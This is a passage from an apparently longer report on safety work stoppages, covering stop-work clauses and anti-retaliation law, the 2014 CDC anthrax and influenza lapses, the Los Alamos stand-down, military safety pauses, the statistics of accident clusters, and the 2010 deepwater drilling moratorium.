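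The steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs agreed instead that if it disputes the hazard, the employee stays off the job while an arbitrator decides whether the condition was unsafe and whether the employee acted in good faith. The company can't discipline anyone who acted in good faith, but it has to make up lost wages only if the condition was unsafe. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, stopped work can't resume until the affected personnel reach a consensus. That gives workers more control over the restart than they have offshore, where one person decides.

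The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, suggests that the strongest protection for union members may be the usual contract clause against dismissal without just cause, which requires an employer to justify any dismissal.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who jointly complain or walk out over safety, whether or not they have a union. A related law provides that employees who leave "abnormally dangerous" work in good faith are not on strike, so they don't violate a no-strike clause in their contract. Neither law offers much protection to a worker who acts alone on a personal doubt. The National Labor Relations Act also excludes supervisors, who are often best placed to stop a job.

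The main weakness of union contracts is their limited coverage. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had no union, and the United Steelworkers describe the offshore workforce as non-union. OSHA says in *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* that it can't enforce a contract's right to refuse, so workers depend on the union to enforce it. The union's guide, which naturally favors bargaining, doesn't compare accidents or stops at sites with and without these clauses.

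### Whether legal protection is a precondition

It is partly true that workers fear punishment, that this fear keeps them from stopping work, and that anti-retaliation law reduces it. Advocates of stronger laws can use these points to argue that stop-work authority won't work without such laws.

Some workers fear punishment. "Whistle blowers get sacked," one Australian offshore worker wrote in the unions' survey. But in the RAD Group's survey, fear of a colleague's anger was a more common reason for silence than fear of punishment, and anti-retaliation laws don't prohibit a colleague's anger.

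In the earlier calculation, the worker would stop only if the $5,000 penalty for a false stop fell below about $2,041. Suppose $4,000 of the penalty comes from the risk of dismissal or a lost bonus, and $1,000 from the displeasure of colleagues. If the worker could always recover the $4,000 through the law, the worker would stop. But if the worker recovered it only 27% of the time, roughly the share of section 11(c) cases that end in a finding for the worker or a settlement, the expected penalty would be $3,920 and the worker would not stop. The worker would have to recover the $4,000 about 74% of the time before deciding to stop.

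That calculation leaves out employers who never retaliate because they fear a complaint. OSHA's figures don't show this effect, so the best evidence of it comes from comparing places with different laws. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied US states whose courts began to forbid employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Injuries fell substantially in these states, and the researchers attribute 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of this protection.

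*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and colleagues, found a similar pattern with laws that protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them. Among workplaces belonging to the same company, injury rates fell in states that adopted such laws, relative to the other states. Both studies support the claim that legal protection improves safety, but neither shows that it does so by leading workers to stop more jobs. Employers may have fixed hazards because injured workers could claim compensation more freely, or because complaints might become public.

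Informal penalties are a serious problem for the argument. In the Australian survey, 44% of respondents were casual workers and 42% worked for a labor-hire or crewing agency. An agency can stop calling such a worker instead of dismissing them. US law applies to this in principle, and OSHA's *Know Your Rights* warns that both a staffing agency and its client may be liable for retaliation. But proving why an agency stopped calling is much harder than proving why an employer dismissed someone, and the worker may not suspect retaliation until the 30 days for filing a complaint have passed.

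Workers at some workplaces also stop work often without any special statute. The water utility's crews routinely handed jobs back, and Toyota's Kentucky workers pull the andon cord under the same section 11(c) that covers most US factories. Stronger legal protection therefore can't strictly be a precondition for frequent stops.

Stops at the utility and at Toyota usually cost little, however, so managers had little reason to punish anyone. The argument is more plausible for a stop that costs a client hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even then, determined managers may be able to protect workers without the law. David Walker of Halliburton recalled organizations that celebrated stops costing millions. But workers can't know whether the next manager will agree, and a law or contract remains in force when managers change. To protect workers who make expensive stops, that law or contract would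 need to cover people who halt other people's work and turn out to be wrong, as the Delaware City agreement does and section 11(c) does not.

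## The 2014 CDC anthrax and influenza lapses and the closures that followed

Anti-retaliation laws help only workers who have noticed a danger and want to act on it. In two lapses at CDC in 2014, dangerous microbes left a laboratory without anyone there realizing it. The agency's director ordered the halts afterward, closing laboratories and banning transfers of material.

### Anthrax

One of CDC's laboratories in Atlanta supports a network of about 150 others that test for anthrax and similar threats in an emergency. In June 2014 its staff were trying out a faster way to identify bacteria, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*. The equipment for this method was in biosafety level 2 laboratories, so the staff had to kill the bacteria before moving them there from a level 3 laboratory.

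On June 5 a scientist treated samples of eight dangerous bacteria with a chemical method borrowed from another CDC laboratory. That laboratory had used the method on bacteria that do not form spores, but anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill. The scientist saw no growth after 24 hours and moved the samples out, delivering some to two other laboratories between June 6 and June 12.

The scientist had planned to destroy the test plates after that check but had trouble opening the sterilizer door, so the plates went back into the incubator. On June 13 a colleague took them out for disposal and found anthrax growing on one. Staff reported it immediately. CDC concedes that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the door had opened the first time.

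CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff and had said on June 30 that about half of them could stop. Nobody became ill. The samples that left the laboratory had been treated for much longer than the sample that grew, and later tests showed that the longer treatment killed nearly all anthrax spores. CDC therefore thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone came into contact with live anthrax.

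CDC's report identifies the main cause as the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. The laboratory had also used a killing method that nobody had validated for anthrax, had no written procedure for confirming that the bacteria in treated samples were dead, and had chosen a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. A relatively new scientist was doing the experiment with too little supervision.

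The same laboratory had mistakenly sent out live anthrax in 2006. Afterwards it required a senior scientist's signature before DNA from dangerous bacteria could leave the laboratory. Nobody applied this rule to the 2014 experiment, which used proteins instead of DNA.

### Influenza

On January 17, 2014, a scientist in a CDC influenza laboratory grew a mild strain of bird flu, H9N2, and two samples of H5N1, which can kill poultry and people. H5N1 most likely got into the H9N2 culture that day, according to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014). The procedure the scientist described takes at least 90 minutes, but entry and freezer records show that the scientist had no more than 51, including a shower on the way out.

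The scientist admitted rushing to make a noon meeting. Colleagues said the workload was heavy because the influenza division was preparing for a World Health Organization meeting on vaccines, for which it typically supplies 50% to 75% of the data.

On March 12, CDC shipped some of the culture to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Georgia. Chickens there died, although H9N2 should not have killed them. The researchers traced the deaths to H5N1 and told CDC on May 23.

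| Date | Who at CDC learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 23 | Head of the team that had grown the virus | Confirmed the contamination that day but did not tell superiors |
| June 23 | Branch chief | Warned a second team that had used the virus and checked with the others |
| July 2 | Influenza division director | Asked for more information |
| July 7 | Division scientist responsible for regulated pathogens | Met the others the next day and agreed to report |
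| July 9 | CDC's compliance official and senior leaders | Notified the federal program that regulates such pathogens |

News of the incident took 47 days to reach the top of the CDC. Its director, Tom Frieden, said he had heard of it only 48 hours before he announced it, according to *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service.

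The branch chief found out on June 23 only because the second team got strange results and asked about them. Until then, that team didn't know its samples contained H5N1. Both teams and the poultry laboratory worked under precautions strict enough for H5N1, and CDC knows of no human exposure. The first team had also planned to send some of the contaminated virus to a children's research hospital. It never sent the material, but CDC could find no record that anyone had destroyed it.

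### Three halts in four weeks

Frieden closed the anthrax laboratory on June 16, three days after the discovery, halting all its work with "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. Agriculture Department inspectors reinforced the order on July 8. CDC's other high-containment laboratories could keep working and sending out material.

CDC had also closed the influenza laboratory by July 11, two days after its leaders learned of the contamination. Frieden presumably gave or approved that order too. The closure applied only to the laboratory where the contamination happened, not to the whole influenza division.

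Also on July 11, Frieden imposed a moratorium on biological material leaving any CDC laboratory at biosafety level 3 or 4. It covered transfers within the agency as well as shipments elsewhere, and killed microbes as well as live ones. This was a single-operator halt, but it reached many CDC laboratories that had made no known mistake. Laboratories under the moratorium could continue their experiments as long as the material stayed inside.

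A ban on transfers suited the problem because in both incidents staff had sent out material they believed was safer than it was. The ban stopped transfers without stopping all research. It could not have kept one virus from contaminating another, but it would have kept the contaminated culture in the building.

The ban also shifted the burden of proof to each laboratory, which had to show that its transfers were safe before resuming them. Frieden set up an internal working group, chaired by a senior scientist with no connection to the incidents, to review the laboratories one at a time. Infection Control Today's *First CDC Lab Resumes Transfer of Inactivated Materials Out of High-Containment Laboratory* explains that the group tailored the safeguards to each laboratory because the laboratories handle different pathogens and do different work.

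Laboratories that directly served patients were the first allowed to resume transfers. On July 24, Frieden lifted the ban for the clinical tuberculosis laboratory, but only so it could send heat-killed bacteria to a level 2 laboratory for genetic analysis, according to MLO's *Safety protocols in place, first CDC lab resumes transfer of inactivated materials* (2014).

CDC said on August 15 that the moratorium would continue during the reviews. It is unclear when the agency lifted the moratorium for the last laboratory, but at least one level 4 laboratory was sending material out again by December. Two wider halts also followed in 2014: a safety stand-down across federal laboratories and a pause in federal funding for some risky influenza research.

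### What the closures cost

The closures most clearly disrupted emergency preparedness. A CDC spokesman told the American Veterinary Medical Association that closing the anthrax laboratory had stopped the supply of testing materials to state laboratories that would respond to a biological or chemical attack (*Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures*, 2014). No attack occurred, so it is unknown whether the interruption would have affected the response.

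The tuberculosis laboratory had processed more than 500 specimens the year before, according to Fox News' *CDC resumes transfers from tuberculosis lab after anthrax mishap*. At that rate, about 18 would have arrived during the 13-day ban. Some doctors may therefore have waited longer for genetic results, though the laboratory could still do other tests on site.

AVMA reported that the closures would not affect disease surveillance or diagnostic reference testing. CDC's choices support this, since it closed only two laboratories and began its reviews with laboratories that serve patients. But AVMA's report was a prediction, and confirming that diagnostics continued as normal would require comparing the number and speed of tests before and during the ban.

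Lower morale and extra spending are harder to attribute to the closures. Outside experts found that morale had suffered, according to Government Executive (2016), but they blamed the incidents and the public response to them. CDC obtained an extra $7.25 million in fiscal 2015 for priorities including laboratory safety, but that money paid for reforms the agency would have needed even if it had not halted any work.

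### Where staff could have acted sooner

Neither of CDC's reports describes anyone who wanted to stop the work and was overruled. People had several chances to prevent or limit the lapses, but permission to stop work would have made little difference in most of those cases.

The supervisor of the anthrax experiment could have sent the plan to senior scientists for review before work began, but CDC had no general rule requiring this. The supervisor had asked for dangerous strains in case harmless ones gave different results, although the equipment could not tell strains of the same species apart. A reviewer who knew this could have removed the hazard by recommending harmless strains.

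On June 5 a second scientist asked whether filtering the samples, which also removes spores, might affect the results. The question nearly led the two scientists to the safety problem, but they treated it as a question about data, filtering half of each sample and comparing the halves. The first scientist knew that the laboratory always filtered anthrax DNA before it left level 3, but assumed that this experiment was different because the borrowed instructions did not mention filtering. The instructions reassured the scientist much as the "bladder effect" reassured the crew at Macondo.

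The receiving laboratories could have refused samples that arrived without written proof that the bacteria were dead, but no procedure required them to ask for it. Such a rule would have created a hold point on receipt that did not depend on staff suspecting a problem.

In the influenza laboratory, the scientist could have postponed some of the work on January 17. A day's delay would have cost far less than halting a drilling rig, but it would have added to the backlog before an important meeting. The scientist had presumably done similar work many times without contaminating anything, and may not have thought hurrying was dangerous.

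The team head had a much better opportunity on May 23, because the hazard was no longer in doubt. According to CDC, the team head first worried that the mistake had wasted a colleague's resources, and later decided that a report was unnecessary because the virus had never escaped containment. CDC's instructions supported this view, since the two charts staff used to decide when to notify managers covered only possible exposures, injuries and illness. Federal guidance also did not classify an unauthorized transfer as a reportable release. The internal office overseeing regulated pathogens had only four people for CDC's main Atlanta campus.

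These ambiguities explain why someone might not have filed a federal form, but they are a weaker excuse for not warning the second team, which needed to know what was in its samples regardless of the reporting rules.

Each further step added a delay for an ordinary reason. The branch chief and the team head were not in the office together again until July 2. The division director wanted more facts, and the people involved could not all meet until July 8. They spent this time deciding whether the event met the definition of a reportable incident, although they could have made a short call to the director's office without committing themselves to anything.

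The delay may have mattered beyond influenza. The poultry laboratory reported the problem two weeks before the first anthrax samples left level 3. If Frieden had heard on May 23 and banned transfers within two days, as he did in July, the samples would have stayed in level 3. An early report would have given him that option, though he might well not have imposed so broad a ban after a single incident that exposed nobody.

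### Fear of reporting

CDC's investigators concluded that the team head had not delayed deliberately. They were CDC scientists judging a colleague, and the team head had a reason to keep quiet about the team's error. But the confusion over the rules makes an innocent explanation believable.

A panel of 11 outside experts, which assessed CDC mostly in August and September 2014, provided better evidence of fear across the agency. It found that staff feared reporting incidents, according to Relias Media's *Panel* (2015). In CDC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015), the panel called leaders' commitment to safety "inconsistent and insufficient at multiple levels". Staff at levels 3 and 4, who work closest to the hazard, gave negative answers to its questions most often.

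Frieden's response to the lapses may have contributed to this. In July he promised "appropriate personnel action" for people who had contributed to the incidents, could have prevented them or had failed to report them properly. The scientist who found the anthrax on June 13 had also helped check the plates a week earlier, so the threat could have applied to the person who raised the alarm. Frieden told Congress in the same testimony that more reports of problems could be a sign of a better safety culture, but staff who heard both statements had reason to wonder whether they would be disciplined for reporting a problem.

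### A scientist clears the room

CDC had another lapse on December 22, 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Technicians in a level 4 laboratory were collecting two sets of samples from infected animals, one to keep as live virus and the other to kill for testing. They mixed up the sets, and a scientist on the study took the wrong one to a level 2 laboratory, where a technician processed it. CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015) describes what happened next.

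The following day the same scientist noticed that the tubes left in the freezer were not labeled as live virus. The scientist told colleagues and immediately called the level 2 laboratory, asking everyone to leave until someone could establish whether there had been a mistake. Colleagues then found the missing tubes in the waste. Leaders heard within an hour of the discovery, according to a CDC statement, and the heads of the level 4 laboratory suspended transfers at once.

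Staff made this stop on suspicion alone. It came too late to protect the technician, who was still well after 21 days of monitoring. Later tests on samples from the days before and after suggested that the misplaced samples had probably contained no live virus. Clearing the room was still the right decision, because the scientist knew only that the wrong tubes might have left.

The summer's reforms may not explain this quick response, since the anthrax scientist had also reported at once in June, before any reforms. In both cases someone might have breathed in or touched a deadly microbe. The influenza incident, the only one that staff were slow to report, involved no suspected exposure. CDC staff may have been good at reporting possible exposures but poor at recognizing that other mistakes mattered.

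The Ebola lapse also exposed a gap in the way CDC had cleared laboratories. The working group had approved the method for killing the virus, and staff followed it. The mistake was in identifying which tubes held killed virus. Nobody had written and approved a plan for the whole experiment. CDC had blamed the same omission for the anthrax lapse six months earlier but still did not require such a plan. The laboratory had also not fully adopted a new certificate on which the people involved in a transfer had to record how they had killed the material. Filling it in might have prompted one of them to check the labels.

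### Whether the reforms held

The outside panel warned that CDC was "on the way to losing credibility," CNN reported in March 2015 (*CDC's 'inconsistent' lab practices threaten its credibility, report says*). CDC replied that the panel had made most of its observations months earlier (CIDRAP, *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety*). CDC later appointed a senior scientist in the director's office to lead on laboratory safety, and the outside experts credited it for this in a follow-up.

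CDC told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that by November 2015 it had carried out 91 recommendations from reviews of its lapses. But GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reported that CDC's plan gave no dates for some of the remaining recommendations. CDC later supplied the dates, and in October 2020 it adopted a policy requiring annual safety inspections of every high-containment laboratory.

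Incident reporting above the agency level has changed less. In 2016, GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department, require its agencies to report laboratory incidents to senior department officials. The recommendation was still open in April 2025. Agencies could discuss incidents at a department council, but its charter did not require them to report any. An online reporting system introduced in 2024 was voluntary.

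This gap is one level higher than the one that delayed the influenza news, so it does not show that a CDC team head would keep quiet today. But a voluntary system has a similar weakness, because it relies on people to recognize that an incident is worth reporting. The influenza team head knew what had happened but did not see why anyone more senior needed to know.

No one can say with confidence whether lapses like the anthrax one became rarer. In September 2016, a second GAO publication with the same main title, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), said that nobody knew how often laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, because laboratories did not have to identify such failures in their incident reports. A Defense Department laboratory had sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years before anyone discovered it in 2015. A low count of known lapses at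 CDC could mean that its staff had become more careful, or that lapses went undiscovered because no chance event, such as a stuck sterilizer door, revealed them.

GAO later suggested that Congress consider an independent regulator, since CDC and the Agriculture Department run many of the laboratories they oversee, according to The Express Tribune. The influenza incident illustrates the problem. CDC's compliance official reported it to another part of CDC. The investigators came from the Agriculture Department, whose poultry laboratory had received the virus and had not said it would report the transfer either.

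## Stand-downs across one organization after a run of incidents

In August 2014, after the lapses at CDC, the White House urged every federal agency that handled dangerous microbes to review its laboratories, even those where nothing had gone wrong. It called the review a safety stand-down.

In a stand-down, leaders respond to incidents by halting normal work across the organization for a short time, often a day, so that staff can review procedures or train. Navy NewsStand's *Naval Aviation Conducts Stand Down to Focus on Safety* (2006) calls the stand-down "a leadership tool" and lists what squadrons should review, including their pace of work, the condition of their aircraft and personal stress.

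A closure stops a particular activity until someone has fixed a known fault. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research in New Mexico, used both a closure and a stand-down in July 2004. On July 9 it stopped many operations with nuclear materials at one site after finding a violation of a safety requirement there. A week later its director stood down the whole laboratory. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory* describes a later closure at Los Alamos, which shut down key plutonium operations for nearly four years.

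Some awareness events are also called stand-downs. Each year OSHA encourages construction firms to hold a "safety stand-down" about falls, where employers typically pause work for a talk or demonstration. The date is set in advance, not in response to an incident.

### Ten months at Los Alamos

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. The laboratory's director, G. Peter Nanos, suspended all but critical work on July 16. According to GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), managers also believed the laboratory's record was getting worse. They were particularly troubled that staff had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened.

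Managers and federal officials sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | Approved to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 75% by July 31, all by August 18 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | 83% by October 25, all by December 16 |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 21% by October 25, 78% by February 3 |

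The stand-down officially ended on May 27, 2005, but almost 90% of the activities had been idle for less than five weeks. Low-risk work could restart once supervisors had met each employee individually and staff had done the required reading and training. Each of the most dangerous activities stayed closed until it had passed a self-assessment, a review board and a separate inspection of its facility.

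The reviews identified 430 problems that staff had to correct before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait. The missing disks had never existed. Someone had entered inventory numbers for disks that nobody created, and employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake.

The cost of the stand-down is unknown. The laboratory estimated $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that oversees it, gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO illustrates the difference with a unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 10% of their time on high-risk work. Once only the high-risk work was still suspended, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 because it treated a unit as idle until all its work had resumed.

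NNSA acknowledged that its method gave too high a figure. The laboratory's estimate was too low, partly because it left out most management and support costs. Including them would have raised it to about $155 million. The true cost was probably between $155 million and $370 million. A more precise estimate is impossible because for the first five months the laboratory did not record how much time employees spent on the stand-down.

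Neither estimate includes the cost of correcting the 3,047 remaining problems or of later delays. An X-ray facility for weapons tests fell six months behind schedule. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 planned components because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. Los Alamos also canceled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom then went into the field without it. But program managers told GAO that almost all the affected programs had caught up by the end of September 2005.

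At the same time, the Department of Energy ordered a narrower halt. On July 23 it stopped work with classified disks and drives at all its sites until each site had counted its own. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks, and the sites other than Los Alamos reported total costs of $13.2 million. The department had identified one hazard and knew what each site had to do before restarting.

Holian (2004), a physicist at the laboratory, questioned whether Los Alamos was unusually dangerous. He compared injury and illness rates in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* and found that from 2000 it had done better than comparable federal laboratories and even the chemical company DuPont. A defender of the decision replied in Physics Today's *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* that the record was still "not good enough". Holian's figures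 weaken the claim that the staff were reckless, but injury rates don't measure how well a laboratory protects secrets or prevents a rare plutonium accident.

The 430 urgent problems are better evidence for Nanos's case, although an equally thorough search might have found as many at another laboratory. Security failures continued after the stand-down. In 2006 a contractor's employee unlawfully removed classified information, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

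### Ships and aircraft

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. It was the fourth accident in seven months for US warships in the western Pacific, after a grounding and two other collisions, according to DefenseMirror's *Rattled By Combat Ship Accidents, US Navy Announces 'Operational Pause'* (2017). That day Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, ordered a pause across the whole service. Commanders were to review basic safety practices and make sure crews followed procedures (Dickstein, *CNO orders Navy-wide pause, broad review after 2nd Pacific collision*, 2017). Each fleet paused for a day or two, at a time its commander chose.

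Bryan Clark, an analyst quoted by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, expected top-priority missions such as missile defense to continue. He also pointed to heavier workloads as a cause that the pause could not remove. The fleet had shrunk since 2000 while demand for ships had grown, so each ship was working about 20% more.

Richardson also announced a separate review of training, navigation, certification and oversight, emphasizing forces based overseas. The Navy published the results on November 2, long after the ships had returned to work, so it did not need to keep the fleet idle while it looked for shared causes. The worldwide pause may still have been sensible, since nobody knew at the time whether the problem was confined to the Pacific.

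The armed services use stand-downs most often in aviation. In April 2023, after two helicopter collisions killed twelve soldiers within a month, the US Army grounded all aviators except those on critical missions until they completed safety training. Active-duty units had about a week to finish the training. The Navy grounded all non-deployed aircraft for a day after three crashes killed six people in one week, according to AVweb's *Navy Holds Safety Pause Monday*.

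The Air Force tried to learn more from its one-day stand-downs in 2018 by having its commands collect concerns from flying and maintenance units and pass them to the service's safety center. Air Force Times' *High ops tempos, lack of aircraft, inexperienced maintainers among mishap risks* (2018) describes the problems that emerged, including an aging fleet that needed more maintenance. A squadron short of experienced mechanics would struggle to tell whether the problem was local, but the safety center could see how many other squadrons shared it. Fixing the shortage would still take years of training and spending.

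### A search through 40 million samples

The White House memo of August 18, 2014, followed the lapses at CDC and a scare over smallpox. It asked agencies to complete their reviews within 30 days and applied to outside laboratories with federal funding too, according to Nextgov's *White House Tells Federal Labs to Take Stock* (2014). The memo urged laboratories to stand down but did not order them to. The Department of Energy's national laboratories stopped work with regulated pathogens until they had checked their stocks. Other laboratories seem mainly to have taken inventory.

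Agencies searched more than 4,000 facilities and examined the inventories and records for over 40 million samples, according to the U.S. government's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the United States* (2014). They found 27 cases of regulated pathogens or toxins in places not registered to hold them, with no sign that anyone had been exposed. Three of the 27 dated from before the memo. Eight cases, involving 100 vials, were at CDC, even though it had been reviewing its high-containment laboratories since July.

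Many of the samples had belonged to researchers who had since left, and nobody had taken responsibility for them. A stand-down can reveal a shared cause like this one, which was fairly easy to address. CDC decided to account for stored samples whenever an employee left.

The Defense Department reported no unregistered material while one of its laboratories was mistakenly sending out live anthrax. The search could easily miss this because it checked whether samples were properly registered and stored, not whether bacteria that were supposed to have been killed were dead. After the CDC anthrax lapse, agencies had good reason to check that too.

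### Why clusters mislead

A run of accidents suggests that something has changed, though accidents also cluster by chance. Leaders who carry on as usual may look negligent. Nanos told his staff that some "very powerful people in Congress" thought scientists couldn't be trusted.

Suppose an organization's serious incidents occur independently, at an average rate of λ a year. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k incidents in a year as λ^k·e^(−λ)/k!. For an average of two a year, the probabilities are as follows.

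| Serious incidents in a year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 18.0% |
| 4 or more | 14.3% |

An organization that has not changed therefore has about a 14% chance of having at least twice its usual number of incidents in a given year. Over ten years, it has a 79% chance of at least one such year.

Los Alamos recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year before its stand-down, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would still be more than a 20% chance of a difference at least this large between two years, so the increase is weak evidence that safety had worsened. The attempted cover-ups gave Nanos a better argument for the stand-down. In 2006 the Navy stood down its squadrons after nine serious aviation accidents, compared with eight a year earlier, which is almost no evidence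 that flying had become more dangerous.

A more recent rise in naval aviation accidents is harder to judge. *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?*, a post by the blogger CDR Salamander, quotes a Military Times article reporting that the Navy had eight of the most serious accidents in fiscal 2024 and 14 in fiscal 2025. Two years with the same underlying rate would differ by at least this much about 29% of the time. The blogger adds that 2024 was unusually safe, which makes the rise look worse, and that the 2025 rate was only just above the Navy's limit for normal variation. He suspects that a few types of aircraft explain the rise, in which case grounding every squadron would waste most crews' time.

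A rise in the accident rate is a more reliable warning when it is based on a larger number of accidents. Inside Defense's *Navy air boss orders 24-hour squadron stand down* reported that a Navy commander ordered a 24-hour stand-down because the rate of fairly minor aviation accidents had risen from 9.86 to 20.25 per 100,000 flight hours in five years. Minor accidents are much more common than fatal ones, so a doubling in their rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

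Leaders shouldn't ignore a small cluster either. If the organization in the example starts with a 10% chance that a new problem has doubled its rate to four incidents a year, then a year with four or more incidents raises that chance to 31%. Such a year has a probability of 57% at the higher rate and 14% at the old one. Luck is still the more likely explanation, but a 31% chance of a serious problem could easily justify a day's review, though it is a much weaker reason to stop work for months.

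### Why incidents usually fall afterwards

If leaders order a stand-down only after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever they do, an effect called regression to the mean. In the example, years with four or more incidents average 4.5. If the underlying rate is still two, the following year will average two, a fall of 56% even if the stand-down has no effect.

The Navy had 17 serious aviation accidents in 75 days in 1996 and then its lowest accident rate ever in 1997. Oneto (1999), in *Safety Climate Assessment in Naval Reserve Aviation Maintenance Operations*, credits a new board that studied human error. The rate was likely to fall anyway after such a bad spell, and it had been halving every decade since the 1950s, though the board may well have helped.

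Regression to the mean also applies after unusually good years. In fiscal 2020 the Navy had no aviation deaths for the first time since it began counting in 1922, according to Military Times' *Navy aviation orders one day stand down following several mishaps* (2020). In October 2020 it ordered a one-day stand-down after two crashes within a week. A year without deaths was likely to be followed by a worse one, even if flying had become no more dangerous.

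No study seems to compare similar units with and without a stand-down. Audacy's *How safety pauses help reduce aviation training deaths* notes that a 2018 GAO study of military aviation accidents did not discuss safety pauses. Poor records also make the effect of stand-downs harder to measure. GAO found that investigators did not always collect information on how much a pilot had flown recently.

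The closest evidence comes from a permanent risk-management plan at a Navy air warfare training center in Fallon, Nevada. The center's rate of serious accidents was 84% lower in the ten years after the plan began than in the ten years before. The rate in the rest of the fleet fell by 21%, which could have been luck. The long periods and the comparison with the fleet make regression to the mean a less likely explanation for the center's improvement. But the plan changed how the center worked every day, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of a one-day halt.

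A service could test stand-downs by choosing at random which squadrons go first and making the others wait several months. Serious accidents are so rare that the test would need to count minor ones as well.

### Whether the halt itself helps

Some critics regard stand-downs as a ritual. Paradies (2022), in *Is it Time for a Safety Standdown?*, argues that they have a short-term effect at best and cites similar accidents that happened afterwards. He sells training in accident investigation, an alternative to stand-downs. Repeated accidents also can't show that a stand-down failed, since there might have been more without it.

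People can get out of practice when work stops. *Analysis of Navy Hornet Squadron Mishap Costs* (Baumann, 2017) found that accident rates among the Navy's Hornet fighter squadrons rose in periods when they flew less. A one-day stand-down would hardly matter, but a long one could make flying more dangerous when it resumed.

Resentment is a more serious problem if leaders blame their staff. Nanos told employees who thought the rules were silly to resign and said he would restart the laboratory with ten people if he had to. Holian called the effect on morale devastating. He told Physics Today (*LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low*) that a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but that two months made no sense. Such threats may also lead people to hide mistakes, one of the problems Nanos was trying to solve.

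Defenders say a halt proves leaders are serious about safety. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Safety First* reports that General David Goldfein, then head of the Air Force, said the 2018 stand-down had renewed attention to safety culture. Staff who hear about safety every week may take more notice when leaders give up a day's work for it. But Goldfein was judging his own decision, and renewed attention may not last.

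Leaders can also order a review without stopping work. In 2024 the Army responded to another series of aviation accidents with a "stand-up", in which experts visited units to train them while flying continued. At the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on Aviation safety stand-up*, reporters asked why the Army had not grounded its aircraft. Major General Walter Rugen replied that a stand-up was "far more empowering" and that the Army had critical operations under way. This approach avoids most of the disruption of a halt, but busy units may rush the training, and crews remain exposed to whatever caused the accidents. Stopping everyone is most justified when leaders suspect a shared and deadly fault but haven't yet found it.

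## Halting one company or the whole industry

An organization that orders a stand-down gives up its own working time, but a government that halts a whole industry imposes losses on others, including companies with clean records. This raises the question of when one operator's accident justifies stopping operators that have not had one.

### The case for stopping everyone

The argument for an industry-wide halt has four premises:

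1. The accident probably had a cause that other operators share.
2. The others cannot yet show that they are free of it.
3. Another accident of the same kind would be intolerable.
4. A halt gives people time to learn or build something that makes the work safer when it resumes.

If the first premise is false, the government can stop only the company that had the accident. If the second is false, it can let operators continue once they pass a check. If the third is false, a warning may be enough. If the fourth is false and the halt changes nothing, it only postpones the danger, because the same people will do the same work in the same way.

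Both sides in the 2010 dispute over deepwater drilling compared rigs with airplanes. David Guest, a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, said that if a 747 failed and crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. The judge who blocked the drilling halt asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" The two remarks are compatible, because a fault in one 747 is a good reason to worry about other 747s but not to ground every aircraft. The dispute was therefore about whether deepwater rigs were alike in the ways that mattered.

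### The 2010 drilling moratorium

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the moratorium on May 28, 2010, while oil was still flowing from the Macondo well. For six months, no company could drill a new well in more than 500 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico or the Pacific, and the regulator would not consider applications to drill one. The order also halted work on 33 rigs, whose crews had to stop at the next point where they could safely secure the well. At least 19 companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs.

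Most of the offshore industry kept running during the deepwater drilling moratorium. The U.S. Government's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) cites an industry association's count of 591 deepwater wells already in production and more than 4,500 shallow-water wells, none of which the moratorium affected. Fewer than 10,000 of the Gulf's about 80,000 offshore oil and gas workers worked on the halted rigs.

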